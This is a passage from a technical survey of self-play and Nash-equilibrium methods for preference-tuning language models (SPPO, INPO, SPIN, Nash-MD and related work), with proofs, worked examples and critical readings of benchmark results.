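$$\log Z_t = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} \;\ge\; \eta \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, P(y \succ \pi_t) = \frac{\eta}{2}$$

The first line uses the fact that u wins exactly half its comparisons with any policy. The inequality in the second line holds because the logarithm is concave, and the last equality holds because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself. For a policy that gives all three answers, the two sides are equal only at u. From any other such starting point, every step increases the divergence. In the first step, the divergence rises from 0.241 to 0.249.

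A smaller η slows this drift without reversing it. In the limit of tiny steps, the policy circles the equilibrium in a closed loop. Large steps send it into the corners, where it gives the same answer almost every time. If the policy could follow the exact update with η = 1000, that answer would be C for one round, then B for two, A for three, C for four and B for five. Each of these policies has an exploitability of 0.4. The average of all of them and the starting model has an exploitability of only 0.055, consistent with the guarantee for averages.

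The proof depends on the preferences forming a cycle. For any equilibrium π\*, the divergence changes by log Z_t − η P(π\* ≻ π_t), so it falls whenever π\* beats the current policy by a large enough margin. In the example, u never beats any policy, so the divergence never falls. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the top-scoring answer has the highest win rate against every policy, so its probability grows relative to every other answer's at each step, and the last policy converges.

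### What a penalty changes

SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Adding one gives self-play somewhere to settle.

Online IPO uses the IPO loss from the previous section, but on pairs that the current policy has just written. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its average gradient has the same direction as the self-play update at the start of this section. To see why, write h for the gap between the winner's and the loser's values of log(π(y)/μ(y)). The loss is then

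$$\left( h - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2 = h^2 - \frac{h}{\tau} + \text{constant}$$

On average, the term −h/τ raises an answer's probability in proportion to P(y ≻ π) − ½. The term h² lowers the probability of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does, as the KL penalty also does. The h² term also contains cross terms between the two answers, which average to zero because both are sampled from the current policy.

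The gradient is zero when

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the best-response formula with the policy as its own opponent, so π is the equilibrium of the regularised game.

This result depends on the loss as well as on sampling both answers from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO, which samples in the same way, generally converges to a different policy. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives them equally often, and the first wins 80% of comparisons. At τ = 1, online DPO settles on giving the first answer 80% of the time, whereas online IPO settles on 57%.

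These results show where online IPO can stop, but not that it gets there. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, fill this gap for a related method, INPO. They use a no-regret rule that includes the penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

(They write 1/η for the step size called η here.) This is the multiplicative-weights update when τ = 0, and a complete best response when η = 1/τ, as in the table of rounds above. Between these cases, each step moves the policy part of the way to the best response and also pulls it back towards the reference model.

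Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for the average policy and, with a penalty, for the last policy as well. If π\* is the regularised equilibrium, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\tau)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) + 8C^2\eta^2$$

where C is at least 1 and depends on how far the policies' log-probabilities can move from the reference model's. The penalty shrinks the old distance by a factor of 1 − ητ, while the step itself adds an error proportional to η². Short steps make the error small compared with the shrinkage. If the steps get shorter at the right rate, the divergence after T − 1 updates is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)).

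In the three-answer example with τ = 0.1, once the policy is near the regularised equilibrium, each step with η = 1 reduces the remaining distance by about 7% on average. Steps with η above about 3.6 push the policy away again. The rounds in the table kept cycling because a complete best response corresponds to η = 10.

Other methods get last-iterate guarantees by changing the opponent or the anchor. Nash-MD uses a blend of the current policy and the reference model as the opponent, extragradient methods use an opponent one update ahead of the current policy, and some methods move the anchor during training.

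INPO also takes less computation than SPPO, because its loss needs only the winner of each pair and no estimated win rates. It draws eight answers per prompt and finds the best and the worst in a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and SPPO reached 32.8%, when both started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and used the same kind of preference model as judge. Both methods use the current policy as the opponent, so the choice of opponent can't explain this gap. The penalty explains little of it either, since INPO reached 41.6% without the penalty.

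### Has cycling happened in practice?

Swamy and colleagues saw this cycling in a simulated four-legged robot. They defined a cyclic preference over the robot's final direction from its starting point, so that each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. As training went on, the robot's final position moved in full circles. The opponent was a short queue of recent attempts rather than the current policy alone, but the robot still behaved as the theory predicts. They ran no experiments on language models.

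The language-model results look different. Wu and colleagues compared their checkpoints with one another using PairRM, the small preference model that served as judge in training. PairRM can express intransitive preferences, so the comparison could in principle have revealed a cycle, but later checkpoints beat earlier ones for SPPO and for repeated DPO and IPO.

This is only weak evidence that cycling isn't a problem. The comparison averages over prompts, so it could hide cycles on individual ones. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings by PairRM win rates on held-out prompts, which favours runs that keep improving by that measure. Most importantly, three rounds may be too few. In the three-answer example without a penalty, a full cycle near the equilibrium takes about 27 steps at η = 1, so three such steps would cover only a ninth of it.

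Zhang and colleagues also trained for three rounds, and removing the penalty lowered INPO's scores only modestly. With a preference model as judge, which allows cycles, the score fell by 1.0 point on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. With a Bradley–Terry reward model as judge, which doesn't allow cycles, it fell by 2.2 and 1.1 points. The losses were not much larger on either benchmark with the judge that allows cycles, so cycling is unlikely to be the main cause. The convergence guarantee doesn't help over so few rounds. At τ = 0.1, the upper bound on the divergence after three updates is at least 640, while the reference model in the three-answer example starts only 0.19 from the equilibrium. The bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until about 32,000 updates.

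Online IPO runs for much longer, up to 30,000 steps. In the summarisation experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, it beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons and showed no statistically significant difference from a version whose opponent was a blend of policy and reference model. But the best setting used τ = 1, which would completely suppress the cycle in the three-answer example. Calandriello and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by its win rate against one fixed model, which wouldn't reveal a cycle.

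A policy that cycled would eventually lose to one of its own earlier versions according to the judge used in its training. A falling benchmark score alone does not show this. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, repeated IPO dropped from 23.8% to 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2 between the first and third rounds, even though PairRM ranked each new version above the last. The answers had grown from about 1,700 to 2,800 characters, and Wu and colleagues think IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

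### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

Self-play also has a weakness that doesn't depend on cycles. Two answers from the same policy can be nearly the same, and an ideal judge would then give each a win probability close to ½. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often strongly favors one answer even when a separate language model rates the two as more than 0.9 similar in meaning. SPPO treats PairRM's scores as precise targets and pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart. In principle, the problem should get worse as training makes the policy's answers less varied.

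Their method, S-SPPO, has two parts. The first part shrinks the targets. If S is the similarity between the winner and the loser, from 0 to 1, the new target is

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An estimated win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.58 when S = 0.8. The second part adds a penalty when the policy's internal representations of the two answers are too similar. The penalty is meant to ensure the policy can still distinguish the answers once the targets have become weaker.

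The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions, which GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (%) | SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| | S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | SPPO | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
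| | S-SPPO | 31.3 | 37.1 | 41.0 |

SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 points, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe collapse. With 500 queries, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the paper gives no error bars. SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose throughout, and with Mistral-7B its scores rose from round to round on all three benchmarks. S-SPPO finishes ahead in every row of the table, so the fix may well help, but these results don't show that ordinary SPPO is unstable.

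It is also unclear which part of the fix prevents the decline, if either does, because Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately only on AlpacaEval 2, where SPPO didn't decline. With a newer version of the benchmark's judge, SPPO scored 44.8% after three rounds. Shrinking the targets alone raised this to 46.2%, the representation penalty alone to 45.2%, and both together to 47.5%.

The paper proves that shrinking each comparison by its similarity keeps the game constant-sum, so the guarantee for the average policy still applies, but to a modified game that can have a different equilibrium. If A and B in the three-answer cycle had a similarity of 0.75 and the other pairs had none, A would beat B only 60% of the time after shrinking, and the equilibrium would give A and B four ninths each and C one ninth. This is an improvement if the judge's preference for A over B was noise, but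 if the preference was real, the new equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.13 in the original game, slightly more than the reference model's. The proof also doesn't quite match the algorithm, which measures the similarity of one pair and uses it to shrink win rates averaged over five answers.

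## Past versions of the policy as opponents

Self-play can cycle because the opponent is always the newest policy. In the three-answer example, a policy that has moved from C to B moves next to A. A loses to C, but that doesn't prevent the move because no opponent gives C any more. An old remedy is to keep earlier versions of the policy among the opponents.

### Four ways to use the past

The phrase "playing against past versions" covers four different procedures. The first is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each round finds the best response to the uniform mixture of all past policies:

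$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_t), \qquad \bar\pi_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \pi_s$$

The table compares fictitious play with the alternatives. θ_t is the weights of the policy π_t at step t, and D_t is the set of answer pairs that π_t wrote, with the judge's verdicts on them.

| Procedure | What the policy trains against | Guarantee | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | The mixture π̄_t | The average policy approaches the equilibrium | Every checkpoint |
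| Previous checkpoint | π_t alone | The average policy, if steps are short enough; none for complete best responses | One extra model |
| Averaged weights | One model with weights θ̄_t = βθ̄_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t | None | One extra model |
| Replay of old pairs | The stored pairs D_t, D_{t−1}, … | None of its own | Text and verdicts |

SPPO uses the previous checkpoint as the opponent. Fictitious play needs far more storage because its opponent is the average of all past policies. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints need about 1.4 terabytes. If the prompts repeat, a developer can store the old policies' answers as text and train against those, but deploying the average policy still requires all the models.

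Replaying old pairs takes much less compute than using a mixture opponent, but it is much weaker because it compares old answers only with answers from the same round. Suppose three past policies always answered A, B and C respectively. A mixture opponent would compare each new answer with all three, while the stored pairs would contain only A against A, B against B and C against C, which give no information. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization also replays old pairs alongside fresh ones.

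### Fictitious play on the three-answer example

The table applies fictitious play to the cycle of A, B and C, starting from the reference model and without a penalty.

| Round | Newest policy | Its exploitability | Average policy (A, B, C) | Average's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference model | 0.12 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Always C | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Always B | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.43, 0.37 | 0.07 |
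| 4 | Always B | 0.40 | 0.15, 0.58, 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Always A | 0.40 | 0.32, 0.46, 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Always A | 0.40 | 0.43, 0.38, 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 7 | Always A | 0.40 | 0.51, 0.33, 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | Always B | 0.40 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.35 | 0.02 |

The average moves towards the even mixture, though not steadily, and its exploitability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t. Every best response is a single answer, so the newest policy is as exploitable in round 100 as in round 2. Successive policies also give the same answer for longer and longer stretches, because each new policy shifts the average by less.

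With a KL penalty, however, the best response varies smoothly with the opponent, so once the average settles, the newest policy settles too. With τ = 0.1, complete best responses to the previous checkpoint cycled indefinitely in the last section, but complete best responses to the average converge. After 100 rounds, the newest policy is within about two percentage points of the regularised equilibrium on every answer, so in this example a developer could keep just the final model. The obstacle is the amount of training, since each of those rounds is a full training run.

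### Why averaging weights is not averaging policies

Storing one set of averaged weights as a shortcut can produce a model that behaves quite differently from the mixture. An example is the average of two past versions of the simplest possible model, whose weights are the log-probabilities of the three answers.

| | A | B | C | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.099 | C |
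| Second version | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.099 | A |
| Mixture of the two policies | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A, winning 64% |
| Model with averaged weights | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 | B, winning 67% |

Averaging log-probabilities favours answers to which both versions assign some probability, so the averaged model mostly gives C, even though each version gave it only a tenth of the time. Training against the averaged model therefore pushes the policy in the opposite direction from training against the mixture, where B wins only 36% of its comparisons.

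The two kinds of average nearly agree when the versions are close together, because a small change in weights changes the probabilities almost linearly. For this reason Munos and colleagues treat averaged weights as a reasonable first approximation in Nash-EMA, their variant of fictitious play. (EMA stands for exponential moving average.)

The printed formula for the opponent's weights, θ̄_t = (1 − β)θ_t + βθ_0, interpolates between the current weights and the initial weights θ_0. This contradicts the accompanying description of θ̄_t as a recursively defined moving average of past weights. The last term should presumably be βθ̄_{t−1}, as in the table of procedures above. The two versions are equivalent at β = 0, which gives self-play, and at β = 1, which fixes the opponent at the initial model.

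The experiment almost certainly used the recursive formula rather than the printed one. At β = 0.999, the printed formula would give the initial weights a share of 99.9%, so the averaged model would be almost identical to the starting model. Yet the averaged model beat the starting model in 97.7% of comparisons. Under the recursive formula, the average mainly covers the last thousand or so of the 10,000 training steps, and the initial weights' share falls below 0.01%.

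The next table shows how often the final policy from each run beat the self-play model on the summarisation task. PaLM 2 Large, which is much larger than the training judge, served as an independent judge. The figures from the training judge include the KL penalties.

| Opponent in training | PaLM 2 Large | Training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 50% | 50% |
| Averaged weights, β = 0.999 | 44.5% | 41.8% |
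| Averaged weights, β = 0.9995 | 36.2% | 33.8% |
| Fixed starting model | 21.1% | 8.2% |

The policy does worse the further the opponent lags behind it. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaged weights may be a poor approximation to the mixture. Another possible cause, given the ordering in the table, is that a lagging opponent is easier to beat and gives a weaker signal. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't include training against a true mixture, and it had only one run per setting.

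A developer can also deploy the averaged model itself. At β = 0.9995, PaLM 2 preferred it to the final policy of the same run in 65.9% of comparisons and to the self-play model in 48.8%, roughly a tie. At β = 0.999, it did no better than the final policy. Munos and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF outperforms all four Nash-EMA models, but PaLM 2 rated one of them level with the RLHF model, and the judge used in training preferred all four to the RLHF model. Some models trained against a blend of the policy and the reference model did better than any of these.

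### SPIN and its human winners

SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), also uses the previous checkpoint as opponent, but it has no judge. It starts from a supervised fine-tuning dataset of prompts with human-written or otherwise trusted answers. In each round, the previous checkpoint π_t answers the same prompts, and the dataset's answer y always counts as the winner over the checkpoint's answer y′. Training minimises the average of

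$$\ell\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')} \right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

This is the DPO loss with π_t as both opponent and anchor, and λ as the penalty strength. In the original experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the first round performed as well as DPO training on 62,000 new preference comparisons, and the second round performed better on most benchmarks.

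The loss is the one used to train a classifier to guess which of two answers came from the dataset. The best possible classifier compares the two answers' values of p(y)/π_t(y), where p is the distribution of answers in the data. At the minimum, λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) must therefore equal log(p(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant, and so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - 1/\lambda}\; p(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a single exact round takes the policy to the data distribution. With a larger λ, each round covers part of the distance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that for λ ≥ 1

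$$\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi_{t+1}) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) \mathrm{KL}(p, \pi_t)$$

Under this formula, each exact round multiplies the difference between log π_t and log p by 1 − 1/λ, up to an additive constant. The policy therefore overshoots the data when λ is below 1 and diverges when λ is below ½.

SPIN therefore imitates its data and doesn't solve for an equilibrium of any preference game. If the human answers in the three-answer example were always C, SPIN would converge to always giving C, even though B beats C.

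Li and colleagues place SPIN within adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods first developed for control tasks such as robotics. One player chooses a reward function that separates the data from the policy's answers as widely as possible, and the other chooses a policy to close the gap. In SPIN, one language model fills both roles, because the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one acts as the reward. The game minimises the KL divergence to the data if the loss is the logistic loss ℓ, and the total variation distance if the loss is linear.

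Their general convergence theorem assumes a linear loss and bounded rewards, and it applies only to the average policy. The KL result above applies to the last policy, but it assumes that every round reaches the exact minimum.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same target, since it minimises KL(p, π) directly, so it is unclear what the opponent adds. Li and colleagues trained three models with each method on 50,000 examples. After three rounds, SPIN's average over four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning's for each model. SPIN scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.6 points on one model and 2.2 on another. An opponent may help a model learn more from limited data, but these gains are modest for a method that must generate new answers every round.

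Li and colleagues also argue that imitation limits what such methods can achieve. Their own variant, SPIF, which keeps rewards bounded, stopped improving after the third of six rounds. This is weak evidence for their argument, because many training methods level off. The limit is less relevant to SPPO and similar methods, in which a judge determines the target rather than a fixed set of answers.

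### A history of opponents in SPIN

The published SPIN algorithm draws the losing answers only from the previous checkpoint, but the official code draws them evenly from the last two. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed this difference and tested its effect on Gemma-2B, a small open model. They kept everything else the same, including an anchor that blended the previous checkpoint with the starting model.

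Average scores over six benchmarks were as follows:

| Losing answers from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 46.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| Last two checkpoints | 46.7 | 47.2 | 47.6 |

More than half of the final difference comes from GSM8K, where the two settings scored 18.1% and 21.2%. In the first round, both settings have the starting model as their only opponent, so the 1.1-point difference between their GSM8K scores gives an idea of the noise. The final gap of 3.1 points is larger, so the mixture probably helped, but a single pair of runs on a small model isn't enough to be sure.

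Alami and colleagues also tried the full history, as in fictitious play, and describe the results as promising. On MT-Bench, the full history slightly improved writing, humanities and science answers, and slightly worsened reasoning when combined with the blended anchor. This barely tests fictitious play, because in round 3 the full history consists of the same two generations as the last-two setting, and the two settings differ only from round 4 onward.

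The theory gives no reason to expect a benefit from old opponents in SPIN. Suppose there are two possible answers, the data contain the first 80% of the time, and the starting model gives each half the time. With λ = 1, one exact round takes the policy to 80%, and it stays there if the opponent is always the previous checkpoint. If half of the losing answers in the next round come from the starting model instead, the first answer is still more common among the winners than the losers, so the exact solution overshoots to 90% before swinging back. Old opponents help in a preference game because the policy needs to do well against all of them, but in an imitation game they are out of date. Any benefit in practice must come from something the exact solution leaves out, such as more varied losing answers or less overfitting to the latest ones.

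### Instability as the checkpoint nears the data

Two later methods address a different problem with SPIN, whose scores sometimes fall after a few rounds. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both attribute this drop to the checkpoint's answers becoming more like the human ones as it improves. If y′ is identical to y, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy.

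This explanation is too strong. Even when a checkpoint's distribution of answers matches the data, its answer to a given prompt will usually differ from the human one. Each of two different answers is then equally likely to be the winner. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, it is lowest when both answers have equal log-ratios, so the exact solution is to leave the policy unchanged. The loss would be flat only if it were linear, or if each prompt had just one answer.

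A more plausible explanation is that the useful signal shrinks as the checkpoint approaches the data, while the sampling noise remains. Also, because the dataset has only one human answer per prompt and this answer always wins, the gap between the two answers can grow without limit, as with DPO in the section on fixed opponents. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when the size of SPIN's gradient fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001 during training.

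SPIN can also widen the gap undesirably, by lowering the probability of the human answers and lowering that of the model's own answers even more. This happened in a training run that Wang, Chen and colleagues examined. Wang, Sun and colleagues found a different problem, which is that SPIN's rewards don't always match the probabilities that determine what the model writes. The human answers had higher rewards than the model's own answers but were less probable. In nearly half of the samples, a higher reward went with a lower probability.

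Their method, T-SPIN, makes two changes. It drops the anchor, so that the loss uses plain log-probabilities, and it adds a comparison with an answer y₀ from the initial model:

$$\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y')\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(\alpha \log \pi(y') - \alpha \log \pi(y_0)\big)$$

Here β is only a weight. It defaults to 0.1, and α defaults to 1. The second term rewards the model for preferring its recent answers to its earliest ones, which still differ even when the recent answers are as good as the human ones.

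SPACE keeps the anchor but scores each answer separately. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, its loss is

$$\ell\!\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \right) + \ell\!\left( -\log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')} \right)$$

The first term falls only if the human answer becomes more probable, so the model can't improve both terms by making everything less probable. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the data distribution and that a policy that reaches it stays there. By the formula above, SPIN with λ = 1 also has both properties, so SPACE's advantage must come from how it behaves when training is imperfect.

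Both teams used 50,000 examples, ran five rounds, and averaged scores over ten benchmarks. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so only columns for the same model are comparable.

| Round | Zephyr-7B: SPIN | Zephyr-7B: T-SPIN without y₀ | Zephyr-7B: T-SPIN | Mistral-7B: SPIN | Mistral-7B: SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
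| 2 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.5 | 48.6 | 52.4 |

SPIN peaks in the third round in both experiments and then loses less than a point. On Zephyr-7B, it finishes at 40.6, the same score as supervised fine-tuning on the same 50,000 examples. T-SPIN finishes 2.9 points ahead of SPIN, and removing the initial model's answers from its training reduces that lead by 1.7 points. Neither version of T-SPIN declines after the third round, so dropping the reference policy may be enough to prevent the late fall.

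In theory, dropping the anchor can undo progress from earlier rounds. In the two-answer example, T-SPIN's first exact round reaches the data's 80%. The checkpoint's answers then have the same distribution as the human ones, so the first term is smallest when both answers are equally probable, and the policy falls back to 54% in the second round. T-SPIN's steady improvement in practice suggests that real training stops well short of the exact solution in each round, and that theorems about exact solutions predict its results poorly.

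Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether updating the opponent matters by training SPACE for extra passes on the answers generated in the first round. The scores levelled off below those of a second round with new answers. This is the most direct evidence that these methods gain from updating the opponent and not just from longer training.

SPACE's lead over SPIN looks smaller when another group measures it. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on three models with five random seeds, and SPACE was 0.3 to 0.9 points ahead after three rounds. Their benchmarks were partly different, but the contrast is also clear on GSM8K, which both groups used. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a lead of 11 points on Mistral-7B after five rounds, while Li and colleagues found a lead of 0.4 points on an instruction-tuned version of that model after three.

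The choice of opponent may explain some of this difference. Li and colleagues trained SPIN on pairs from the two most recent rounds, as the official code does, and SPIN's average scores barely fell on any model. The runs in the table above appear to have used only the latest checkpoint's answers. But Li and colleagues stopped their comparison after three rounds, which is when SPIN's scores peaked in the other two experiments.

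## A geometric mixture of the policy and the reference model

Keeping many old policies as opponents takes a lot of storage. However, most training runs already keep one old model, the reference model, in memory to compute the KL penalty. Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, builds its opponent from this model and the current policy. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods in which each step balances improvement against distance from a starting point.

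### One update of Nash-MD

The opponent is a geometric mixture m of the policy π and the reference model μ:

$$m(y) = \frac{\pi(y)^{1-\beta}\, \mu(y)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')^{1-\beta}\, \mu(y')^{\beta}}$$

β is the weight on the reference model. At β = 0 the mixture is the current policy, and at β = 1 it is the reference model. The table shows the mixture for β = 0.25 in the three-answer example, assuming the policy has moved most of the way to C.

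| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reference model μ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| π to the power 0.75 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.846 |
| μ to the power 0.25 | 0.880 | 0.740 | 0.562 |
| Product | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.476 |
| Mixture (product divided by its sum, 0.764) | 0.205 | 0.172 | 0.623 |

An ordinary weighted average of the two distributions would give 0.225, 0.150 and 0.625, which is close to the geometric mixture. The two kinds of average differ more when one model gives an answer a probability near zero. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in 100 million, its factor at β = 0.25 is 0.01, so the mixture rarely produces the answer even if the policy often does.

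Each update has three steps:

1. Form the mixture m_t of the current policy π_t and the reference model, with weight β = η_tτ, where η_t is the step size and τ is the penalty strength.
2. Find each answer's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m_t).
3. Choose the policy that does best against the mixture while staying near it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \big[\, \eta_t\, P(\pi \succ m_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, m_t) \,\big]$$

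The mixture is therefore both the opponent and the anchor. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the mixture by exp(η_t P(y ≻ m_t)) and normalises. With β = η_tτ as in the first step,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\beta}\, \mu(y)^{\beta}\, \exp\big(\eta_t\, P(y \succ m_t)\big)$$

With η = 1 and τ = 0.25, one such update to the policy in the table changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.17, 0.20 and 0.63. Against the mixture, A wins 32% of its comparisons, B wins 67% and C wins 51%. B's probability rises because B beats C. A's probability also rises, even though A usually loses to the mixture, because the reference model often produces it.

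### What the theorem guarantees

Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy, and not just the average, converges to the equilibrium π\* of the regularised game. The theorem assumes exact win rates and an exact update for every possible answer. The proof combines two inequalities. The first follows from the definition of the mixture:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, m_t) \le (1 - \eta_t\tau)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) + \eta_t\tau \big[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(m_t, \mu) \big]$$

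The second is a standard property of mirror descent:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, m_t) + \eta_t \big[ \tfrac{1}{2} - P(\pi^* \succ m_t) \big] + 2\eta_t^2$$

Substituting the first into the second brings together the win rate against the mixture and the penalties of π\* and the mixture. These add up to η_t times ½ − P_τ(π\* ≻ m_t), where P_τ is the payoff with penalties counted. An equilibrium policy never has a payoff below ½, so this term is at most zero, which leaves

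$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta_t\tau)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

The opponent is the mixture because the first inequality produces a penalty term for the mixture, and this term combines with the win rate into a single payoff only if the win rate is also measured against the mixture.

If the step size is η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), counting from t = 0, the inequality gives the main result:

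$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

At τ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The corresponding bound for INPO, which uses the current policy as its opponent, does so only after at least 32,000 updates.

### The same update with the current policy as opponent

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game gives the same formula, except that P(y ≻ π_t) replaces P(y ≻ m_t), so each answer's win rate is against the current policy rather than the mixture. INPO uses this update. In theory, comparing the two rules therefore isolates the effect of the opponent.

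Zhang and colleagues prove that INPO, which uses self-play with a penalty, has last-iterate convergence at the same 1/T rate as Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues don't expect this of self-play in general, because the policies may circle the equilibrium. Nash-MD's advantage is a smaller constant, which is the same for every reference model. INPO's bound contains a factor that depends on how far the policies' log-probabilities can move from the reference model's. A similar guarantee for MTPO, another self-play method, weakens as the smallest non-zero probability that the reference model gives to any answer shrinks. Because a long answer can have an extremely small probability, such a bound guarantees little for language models.

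MTPO comes from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which extends preference games to whole conversations. The paper also gives a variant, MTPO-τ, that uses Nash-MD's opponent, and proves that this variant converges with the same step sizes.

The table shows both rules applied to the three-answer example, with τ = 0.1 and the theorem's step sizes. At the equilibrium, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.46, 0.21 and 0.33. The divergence is KL(π\*, π).

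| Updates | Weight β in the latest update | Nash-MD (A, B, C) | Divergence | Self-play (A, B, C) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.78, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.52, 0.02, 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.22, 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.29, 0.11, 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.34, 0.54, 0.11 | 0.28 |
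| 7 | 0.25 | 0.33, 0.20, 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.43, 0.23, 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.60, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.09 |

The first update is a complete best response to the reference model and takes both policies further from the equilibrium. Self-play then cycles, giving mostly C, then mostly B, then mostly A. Nash-MD overshoots towards C once and then settles. After ten updates its divergence is 0.003, while the theorem guarantees only a value below 73.

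The difference comes from when each rule computes the win rates. Both rules pull the policy towards the reference model and push it towards answers that win. Self-play computes the win rates before the pull, so they are measured against a policy that the penalty is already changing, while Nash-MD computes them after the pull. The difference shrinks as steps get shorter, because each pull is then smaller. Computing the win rates after the pull doesn't guarantee better results with real models. In the experiments in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), Nash-MD lost to regularised self-play.

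### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

A language model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Sampling from the exact geometric mixture is impractical because normalising it requires a sum over all possible answers. Picking one of the two models at random to write the whole answer doesn't work either, because that samples from the ordinary weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

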